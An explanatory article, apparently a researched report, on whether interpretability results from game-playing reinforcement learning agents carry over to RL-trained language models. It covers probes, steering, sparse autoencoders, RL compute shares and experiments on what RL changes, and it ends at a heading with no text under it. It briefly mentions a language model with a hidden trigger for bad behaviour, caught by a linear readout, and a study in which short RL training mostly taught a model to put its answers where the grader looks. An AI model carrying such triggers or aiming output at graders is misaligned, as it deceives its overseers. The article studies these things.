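# Do interpretability results from game-playing agents carry over to language models trained with reinforcement learning?

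## What are the two kinds of agent, and what counts as a transfer?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by giving its actions a score, called a reward, and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The best-known early networks trained this way played games such as Go, chess and Atari titles. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

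Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned by examining its internals, not only its behavior. Some of its more detailed results about planning and goals come from small game-playing networks, including a recurrent network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a convolutional network that looks for cheese in mazes. These networks are convenient to study because they take little compute to run and researchers can check claims against the board. Language models are the systems people use and worry about, but they are much harder to study. Whether the results carry over to them depends on how similar the two kinds of system are and on what counts as carrying over.

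### An agent that learns one game

A game-playing agent here is a network, usually small and convolutional or recurrent, that starts from random weights and learns to play a game by reinforcement learning. CoinRun, for example, is a Mario-style platform game that generates its own levels. At each step, the network receives the screen as pixels (the observation) and outputs a move (the action). The game then enters a new state and gives a reward if the character gets the coin. The network's moves are close to random at first, but over many playthroughs, training makes whatever moves tended to precede reward more likely.

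*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard formal version. After action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected return. The return of one playthrough $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

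$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Any information about coins and ledges that researchers find in the trained network was learned from this game, because the network started with random weights. The screen shows no instruction to get the coin, so if the agent has anything like a goal, training put it into the weights.

### A language model that meets reward late

A language model goes through several stages, and most of what it knows comes from the first. In pretraining it sees billions or trillions of examples, by the rough count of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as

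$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives high probability to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. The result, called a base model, can write and recall facts, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Its knowledge, habits and associations at this point are its pretraining prior, and a game-playing agent has no counterpart to them.

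The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and train it to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in one of two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers chose the second form because every prompt they used has an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might swamp the training signal. They ran this stage twice from different starting points to produce two separate models,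 Instruct and Thinking. A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

Training recipes for language models vary. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model with three phases of base training (pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long texts), followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Preference tuning often means direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* classifies this as a non-RL method, so a model can learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares open models stage by stage, including Apertus 1.5 8B, whose reinforcement learning comes before its preference optimization. Another is a version of OLMo 3 7B called "RL-Zero", whose developers applied reinforcement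 learning to the base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Despite the "zero" in its name, this model started from pretrained weights, unlike an agent that starts from random ones.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how they interact with an environment. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a setup in which an episode consists of one prompt and one completion. No new state follows the completion, and all of it receives a single reward, usually without discounting. A CoinRun agent acts, sees the result and acts again, hundreds of times. Language models that learn to use tools are partly like game-playing agents in this respect, because they also get responses from an environment.

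| | Game-playing agent | RL-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Random | Those of a pretrained model |
| Size | Usually millions of parameters or fewer | Usually billions of parameters or more |
| Observations | Pixels or a grid from one game | Text, sometimes images and tool outputs |
| Actions | A few moves or buttons | Tokens from a large vocabulary, and through them tool calls |
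| Memory | None, or a recurrent state | The text so far, within a length limit |
| Source of the goal | The training reward, fixed for one task | The prompt, on top of habits from training |
| Written reasoning | None | Often a chain of thought |
| Share of reinforcement learning | All of the training | A later stage, of varying size |

### The tools

Most interpretability tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. In a convolutional agent, activations are arranged in a stack of grids called channels, each with one value per board position. In a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, researchers mostly look at the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The definitions below follow *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

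A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations. Researchers have used linear probes to look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned to play without human knowledge of the game.

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with activations from another and measures what changes. If $M$ is a score for the output (say, how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome"), the effect of the replaced activations is the drop in that score from the untouched run to the patched one:

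$$\text{effect} = M_{\text{untouched}} - M_{\text{patched}}$$

Suppose a model is about to answer "Paris", and a researcher copies in a few activations from a run that ended in "Rome". If the answer changes to "Rome", those activations helped determine it.

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that a researcher adds to a model's activations $h$ to shift its behaviour without changing its weights. The new activations are $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. For example, if a chat model refuses the requests in one set and answers those in the other, the difference gives a vector that can make the model refuse more or less.

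Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this problem by learning a large dictionary of features and approximating each activation vector $h$ with a combination $\hat{h}$ of only a few of them. Its standard training loss, $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, penalises reconstruction error and large feature activations $z$. The second penalty drives most of the activations to zero. One feature might, for instance, be active mainly on words of praise.

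A circuit is a part of the network's computation that produces some behaviour, drawn as a graph. The standard example is the induction circuit in small transformers. Given the sequence A B C A B, one attention head records at each token which token came before it. A second head uses the record at C, which shows that C followed B earlier, to predict that C comes next. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features instead of heads or layers. A very small feature circuit would be a feature for "this request is dangerous" feeding into a feature for "begin a refusal".

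Of these tools, probes take the least effort to use, and their results are the easiest to over-interpret. A probe is a separate classifier trained on labels. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) states, it measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the network uses it. For example, a probe might find the colour of the sky in every layer of a CoinRun agent even if the agent's jumps never depend on it. The probe may also compute the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible enough probe can construct a property from random noise if the test set is small. A probe's failure to find a property is also only weak evidence that the property is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe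 cannot read.

The remedy is to intervene. In amnesic probing, a researcher takes the direction $w$ that the probe found and removes it from the activations,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and then sees whether behaviour gets worse. If it does, something along that direction mattered. If it does not, the question stays open, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. For some purposes none of this is necessary. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, where a simple linear readout separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random untriggered one). An alarm needs only that. A claim about how the model decides needs more.

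### Method, finding, lesson

People who say that a result on game-playing agents "transfers" to language models can mean quite different things by it.

A method transfers if the same procedure gives causal control over a language model. To show this, an intervention must change behaviour in the predicted way, on inputs not used to build it, and by more than a simple baseline such as a random vector of the same size. The two networks need not be similar inside. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector can work through unintended pathways, so the method's success is weak evidence about mechanism. They also report that researchers have applied steering vectors and several other tools developed for transformers to recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV, "with varying success". This makes transfer across architectures plausible, but in those cases both networks had learned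 from text.

A finding transfers if the same mechanism is present in both systems, but it is not obvious what "same" means when one network is a stack of grids and the other is a transformer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways mechanisms in two language models might correspond: they do the same job, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. He tested a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of one model family with nine random seeds each. The heads appeared at about the same point in training in every model (roughly two billion tokens in), but their positions varied considerably more.

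Most of these comparisons don't make sense between a Sokoban player and a chatbot, because the two share no training text or weight space. We can only compare whether their parts do the same job and connect in the same way. Such similarity is close to what Barez and colleagues call weak universality, where networks share an algorithm but encode it differently. They judge it better supported than strong universality, where the representations themselves converge.

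Even this weaker standard is hard to meet. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the surface form of single tasks, for instance by switching from active to passive sentences, and tested whether the circuit from one variant still worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. If circuits are this sensitive within one task, we shouldn't assume that a planning circuit survives a change of architecture, training data and task together. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity score for activations across language models was 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it, and concludes that findings about late-layer reasoning are unlikely to generalise. That conclusion goes a bit further than the score supports, because two networks can run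 the same algorithm with very different activations. The paper's other warning, that models can share features that play no causal role in them, seems safer. Showing that a finding transfers therefore requires step-by-step interventions in both kinds of agent, not just matching probe results.

A lesson, meaning a standard of evidence or a warning, transfers if it still holds for language models. One example is that finding information in a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. The evidence for transfer is that the error the lesson guards against also occurs in language models, or that applying the standard reveals mistakes there. Lessons transfer most easily, partly because they are the weakest claims.

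### Would it have come anyway?

For all three claims, the order of publication is not enough to show that an earlier result led to a later one. If a technique works on a maze network one year and on a language model the next, researchers may have been about to try it on language models anyway. The claim is stronger if the later work names the earlier one as its source, and weaker if the idea was already in use elsewhere.

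Interpretability tools often originated outside research on game-playing agents. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular through studies of linguistic structure, sparse autoencoders descend from work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, and the circuits programme began with image classifiers. A language-model result that uses one of these tools does not count as a transfer from game-playing agents unless somebody can show the link. A result from a game-playing agent may still be good independent evidence that the tool works.

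The best record of what researchers expected at the time is Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability that began to appear in December 2022 and included an instalment on reinforcement learning. Nanda opened that instalment with a disclaimer that his expertise was in language models and that these were "fairly uninformed takes". He asked whether trained agents model their environment or are just bundles of heuristics, whether they represent goals, and whether they plan. He expected some progress, since the same kinds of technique should work on any neural network, but he thought these agents would be even harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. One difficulty he foresaw was that the training target keeps changing, because whether an action is a good idea depends on which actions the agent will take later.

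Nanda mostly wondered whether the lessons of existing interpretability work would transfer *to* reinforcement learning. He listed game agents and language models trained on human feedback under one heading, with CoinRun and small gridworlds a few lines above the problem of finding circuits for longer-term planning. But he expected ideas from earlier work on language-model circuits to apply well to the language models, and he did not propose solving the game-agent problems first and applying the answers to language models.

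## How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

A CoinRun agent learns everything through reinforcement learning, while a language model learns only part of what it knows that way. One rough measure of how alike they are is the share of the language model's training compute (the total computation used to train it) that went into reinforcement learning. That share was tiny for most models in 2024. It may be more than half for a few models released in 2026, though the public evidence is patchy.

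Developers usually give the ratio $r$ of reinforcement learning to pretraining, not its share of all training. If we ignore the smaller stages, that share is $r/(1+r)$, so a ratio of 10% means a share of about 9%, and a ratio of 100% means half.

### The published figures

The clearest early baseline is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which includes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore took less than 0.2% of the total.

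DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, R1-Zero, from the same pretrained weights (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that run at 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. This is still a small fraction, though it is twenty times the 5,000 hours used for all of V3's post-training. The V3 figure also leaves out some of the reinforcement learning behind V3's behaviour, because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on outputs from the R1 series, and the reinforcement learning that produced those outputs happened in other networks.

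OpenAI has released no comparable hours for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) guesses that reinforcement learning raised the total training cost of the earliest reasoning models to something like 1.01 times that of the base model. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Reinforcement learning's share of the total could rise this quickly because it started so small. On Ord's illustrative numbers, a tenfold increase only takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. A second tenfold increase makes reinforcement learning cost about as much as pretraining, doubling the original cost, and a third multiplies that total by 5.5.

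xAI claimed to have reached that level in July 2025, or at least many people read the claim that way. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. The Information reports the comparison as ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, the co-founder Jimmy Ba went further at the launch and claimed ten times more than any rival, which xAI was hardly in a position to know. The announcement has no figure in hours or operations and does not say that the two stages were equal. For that, Ord relies on a chart in the launch video, which he says suggests it.

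The later *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a more modest post-training budget, at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. This figure again covers all of post-training, and the reinforcement learning part is hard to isolate because of how DeepSeek trained the model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, search and other domains, using large amounts of reinforcement learning. It then used them to generate training data for the final model, which it trained for thousands of further reinforcement learning steps. If the budget includes the specialists, part of it went to training models that DeepSeek did not release as V3.2.

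The highest published shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. The compute comparison covers all post-training, not just reinforcement learning. Most of the post-training probably was reinforcement learning, given the 20-fold increase, but Cursor gives neither a split nor absolute numbers.

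The share of reinforcement learning is harder to determine for Cursor's next models because the available compute figures combine it with other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, then applying a long stage of continued pretraining on code, a short supervised stage and reinforcement learning. A Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's compute, according to a second-hand summary in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same base, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of compute to "additional training and RL".

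If the remaining 15% is the compute used to train the base model, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. But "additional training" presumably includes next-token prediction on code, as it did for Composer 2, so reinforcement learning accounts for at most 85% of the total. If half of the added compute were continued pretraining, its share would be about 43%. Since Cursor did not train Kimi K2.5, its figure for the base may well be an estimate.

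OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they split training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's best-known chart of reinforcement learning compute, from the o1 announcement, has no numbers on its horizontal axis. In October 2025, Ord thought the three companies did not yet use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but were probably close. This is an informed guess and is already a year old.

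SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, argues that OpenAI probably used less total compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If both of these outside analyses are right, a high share of reinforcement learning in GPT-5's training would partly reflect a small base model, because the same reinforcement learning run makes up a larger share of the total when pretraining uses less compute.

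### Equal compute in which unit?

"Compute" can mean GPU time or arithmetic operations, and few of these disclosures specify which. Khatri and colleagues' 3.75% for R1-Zero is a ratio of hours. To convert hours to operations, we need the utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves:

$$\text{operations} = \text{GPU hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

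Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time before anyone can score them. Pretraining uses text that already exists, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for reinforcement learning.

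Suppose a developer spends a million hours on each stage, on the same chips. At the midpoints, pretraining runs at 0.25 and reinforcement learning at 0.125. The hours and the peak speed cancel, so reinforcement learning performs half as many operations as pretraining, or a third of the total. Other values in the ranges give quite different answers:

| Utilisation assumed, with equal GPU time | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning's share of operations |
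|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 0.25 | 0.125 | 33% |
| Lowest pretraining, highest reinforcement learning | 0.15 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Highest pretraining, lowest reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Midpoints, with the range from the appendix | 0.25 | 0.055 | 18% |

The last row is there because Denain and Wu give inconsistent figures. Their appendix gives a range of 0.01 to 0.10 for reinforcement learning, which nearly halves the share calculated from the midpoints.

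So if xAI's "pretraining scale" refers to GPU time, reinforcement learning may have accounted for about a third of Grok 4's training operations, or less. Measured in operations, R1-Zero's 3.75% would fall to just under 2%. Reinforcement learning would need about twice as much GPU time as pretraining to perform the same number of operations.

GPU time is the better unit for cost. Counting operations comes closer to measuring how much training the network received, but it still overstates reinforcement learning's share, because many of those operations only produce text. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, one group of GPUs generated answers while another updated the weights. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training then favoured the answers that scored above the average for that prompt. If all 16 were right, or all 16 wrong, none scored above the average and the model learned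 nothing from that prompt, however much computation the answers took.

### How much can one reward teach?

Ord argues more generally, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), that reinforcement learning achieves little for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each one. Once the model can largely predict the next token from context, Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token.

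In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any reward. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.47 bits from an attempt, and at 99% it gets 0.08.

Ord thinks the first reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens per attempt. Pretraining on that many tokens would provide about 30,000 bits of information, while a reinforcement learning attempt provides at most one. For a task that needs a million tokens, the ratio is about three million to one. Adding more compute doesn't close the gap if developers use the compute for longer tasks.

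Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and actual learning may fall well below them in either kind of training. One bit of information about whether a program works is also more useful to a programmer than one bit about the wording of a careless online comment. Partial credit raises the limit too, and developers use it. DeepSeek scores general tasks for V3.2 against a rubric written for each prompt, and Cursor rewards coding style and communication as well as correct code.

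The argument also applies to game-playing agents, which is a reason not to take it too far. A CoinRun agent that gets a single reward for the coin, after hundreds of moves, also learns from little feedback. It still becomes competent because its network is small and playing the game many times takes little compute. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's agents became superhuman at Atari games and Go, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He hypothesizes that language models will similarly gain deep skill in the areas that developers train on, with less of the unplanned breadth that pretraining gave.

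Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's other essay, the one on scaling. Ord compared two panels of the o1 chart. Letting the model write 100 times more at the time of use raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. Epoch AI objects that the evidence is a few points on a chart without axis numbers, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. Methods have probably improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their own recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used.

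This is a good objection to the 10,000-fold figure, which is unreliable, but it weakens the information argument much less. A better algorithm can use more of the information in each reward, but a pass-or-fail result still carries at most one bit.

### Why the share is a weak proxy

There are several reasons to doubt that using half of a model's training compute for reinforcement learning makes it halfway similar, internally, to a game-playing agent.

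In the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers note that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. A maze agent has no comparable ability when its training starts. How well reinforcement learning works also depends on the pretraining before it. Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that predicted code better ended up with higher rewards. We therefore can't use each stage's share of the compute to measure how much it contributed to such a result.

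The same amount of reinforcement learning can also have different effects. Khatri and colleagues found that training approached a success rate of 61% instead of 52% when the model's final layer used more precise arithmetic. Measuring reinforcement learning's share of compute would not capture this difference.

A small share of training can still change a model substantially. Ord estimates that about 1% extra training compute was enough for early reasoning models to make good use of chains of thought some 30 times longer. A reward can have a large effect on behaviour if it only has to make an existing ability more common. Even 1% of a language model's training is also a lot of computation. The 5,000 GPU hours of V3's post-training are probably more than a small maze agent needs for all of its training, so they could in principle be enough to produce mechanisms as elaborate as any in the maze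 agent.

The share can still inform a first guess about where a plan or goal inside a language model came from. When post-training took 0.2% of the training hours, it was reasonable to guess that it came mostly from text. For Composer 1.5, that guess needs evidence, which requires comparing the network's internals before and after reinforcement learning.

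## What does reinforcement learning change inside a language model?

Reinforcement learning builds every mechanism in a game-playing agent, but a language model already has many mechanisms before reinforcement learning begins. The training could build new ones, or it could make the model use its existing ones more often and in situations where they are more useful. If it mostly does the latter, the model's plans and goals came largely from text, and studies of how game-playing agents acquire theirs are less useful for understanding the model's.

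### Could the base model already solve it?

Much of the argument is about behaviour and uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 but a pass@256 of about 0.92. Many attempts come closer to showing what the model can do at all than a single attempt, which shows what it usually does.

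Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning does not discover new strategies in language models, although it does so through exploration in its traditional settings. Training often improved pass@1, but the base models matched or exceeded the trained ones on pass@$k$ at large $k$. On their account, every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models, and training had removed some correct ones.

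This is plausibly because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most need new reasoning, so it learns nothing from them, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. The paper claims that a curriculum that builds up from easier problems to hard ones can overcome this limit. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *ProRL* that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves.

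Part of the disagreement is about what pass@k can show. A model might newly solve five problems and lose the ability to solve eight, and the average would show only the net loss. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) avoids this by sampling every problem 256 times and separately counting the problems only the base model solves and those only the trained model solves. Pass@k also counts a lucky guess as a solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply to Yue and colleagues that training mainly makes the reasoning correct, which a test that checks only final answers can miss.

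*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new composite abilities out of simpler ones. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. By pass@256, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, although it could already do every step. Whether to call the ability new is partly a matter of definition, but interpretability researchers can ask more specifically whether the network contains a mechanism it didn't have before.

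### Teaching the strategies first

One difficulty is that nobody knows everything a base model learned from its pretraining text. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reduced this problem by inventing a task and teaching the model the strategies for it. The task was arithmetic on eleven numbers, each replaced by a random symbol so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on the mathematics it already knew. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a known starting value. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting value.

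There are two ways to write out a solution. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. The researchers used supervised examples to teach some models only forward reasoning, some only backward reasoning, and some a random mixture. All three kinds reached about 80% on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward only for the right final answer. The table gives accuracy on harder problems of six to nine steps:

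| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the models with both strategies learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, which was the largest source of improvement. Reinforcement learning could also make a strategy much more reliable, as when the backward-only models went from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion. But the forward-only models stayed at about 11% on inversion, and the researchers never saw a model discover the strategy it lacked.

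Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar when they chained several problems together. Models that had seen two-part chains in their supervised examples learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Models without such examples did not improve, although they could solve the individual parts. They acknowledge that this conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills.

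This is good evidence for selection, but the set-up made that result more likely. The runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, the researchers trained only a small add-on to the weights, and the objective penalised the model for drifting far from where it started. The experiments don't settle whether longer training on hard problems produces new strategies, as *ProRL* claims.

### About ten features out of 12,288

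Training separate sparse autoencoders on a model before and after reinforcement learning makes it hard to see what changed internally, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and feature 500 in one autoencoder does not correspond to feature 500 in the other. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solve this with Fixed-SAE Track, which uses a single dictionary of features for the whole training run.

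They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps with GRPO and kept 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. The model earned a reward only if it gave the right number inside a required answer wrapper, such as a pair of tags. From every checkpoint they collected residual-stream vectors at layer 27 of 28, taken at the last token of the prompt. They pooled and standardised these vectors, and trained one sparse autoencoder on them with 12,288 features, of which 32 can be active at once. They then froze the dictionary and used it to encode each checkpoint again. If $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the activation of feature $f$ on example $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the feature's mean activation and its drift over training are

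$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

A positive drift means that training amplified the feature.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.060 at layer 27 and 0.013 at layer 6, so the change was mostly near the output. The amplified features were active on arithmetic operators, the delimiters around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. The suppressed features were active on things like the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the amplification happened in the first 50 steps.

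Du and colleagues then tested whether these features cause the improvement, by adding the amplified directions to the starting model. They scored answers strictly (right number, in the wrapper) and leniently (right number, in any format), and counted how often the model used the wrapper at all:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Use of wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
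| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

This short training mostly made the model put its answers where the grader looked for them, and a steering vector did the same. The difference between 0.192 and 0.175 is well within the error bars. The abstract reports that steering recovers about 80% of the gain, but in this table it recovers all of it.

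Another experiment in the paper fits the selection account less well. Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features changed it by only 0.008. Turning the arithmetic features up by hand in the starting model, using a fixed vector, recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gain from reinforcement learning. It should have recovered about the whole gain if reinforcement learning had simply turned these features up. The trained model kept the features active as it wrote, but they faded in the starting model. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed whatever keeps them active, which a fixed vector can't reproduce.

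The researchers also ran a pass@k test on a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. But its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so we can learn little from this test about problems that are really beyond a base model.

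Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 0.408, up from 0.300, and the model used the wrapper 98% of the time. The 0.300 seems to be the score before any reinforcement learning, since the table labels it "base" and lists almost no use of the wrapper. If so, the gain covers all of training, not just the extra steps. Du and colleagues call it a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. A comparison with prompting also suggests that reasoning improved. A few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model to 0.748 on GSM8K, almost level with the trained model's 0.760, but only to 0.452 on the harder MATH-500, where the trained model scored 0.614.

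These results come from a small model, and the feature analysis also relies on a short training run. The dictionary leaves about half the variance in the activations unexplained, so a new feature could be in that half. The formatting pattern reappeared in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the removal experiments on those models were inconclusive. The abstract also mentions a synthetic benchmark with known features, meant to test whether reinforcement learning can create a new one. That would be the most direct test of the question, but the paper gives no results for it.

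### A language model that learns Tic-Tac-Toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained language models to play a game, which allows a closer comparison with game-playing agents. They used GRPO on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, for up to 2,240 steps. The trained models found the best Tic-Tac-Toe move 27% to 76% of the time. The original models did so 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format, so formatting cannot explain most of this gain.

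Probe scores, however, barely changed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a probe for whose turn it was had an AUC of 1.000 before and after training. The score fell from 0.861 to 0.856 for the strategic situation, such as a line the player must block, and from 0.686 to 0.684 for board symmetry. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither adds nor removes information about these concepts, and only changes which features dominate.

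This shows less than it may seem to, because the whole board is in the prompt and a probe measures only whether information is available. The model went from almost never choosing the best move to often choosing it, so training must have changed how it uses that information. Nagar and Tan looked for where the model chooses its move by taking 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copying activations from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the prediction to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This locates where the trained model chooses its move, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created the computation that leads to that choice. The researchers also read activations only at the end of the prompt, so they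 would have missed anything that happens while the model writes out its reasoning.

### How much of the network changes?

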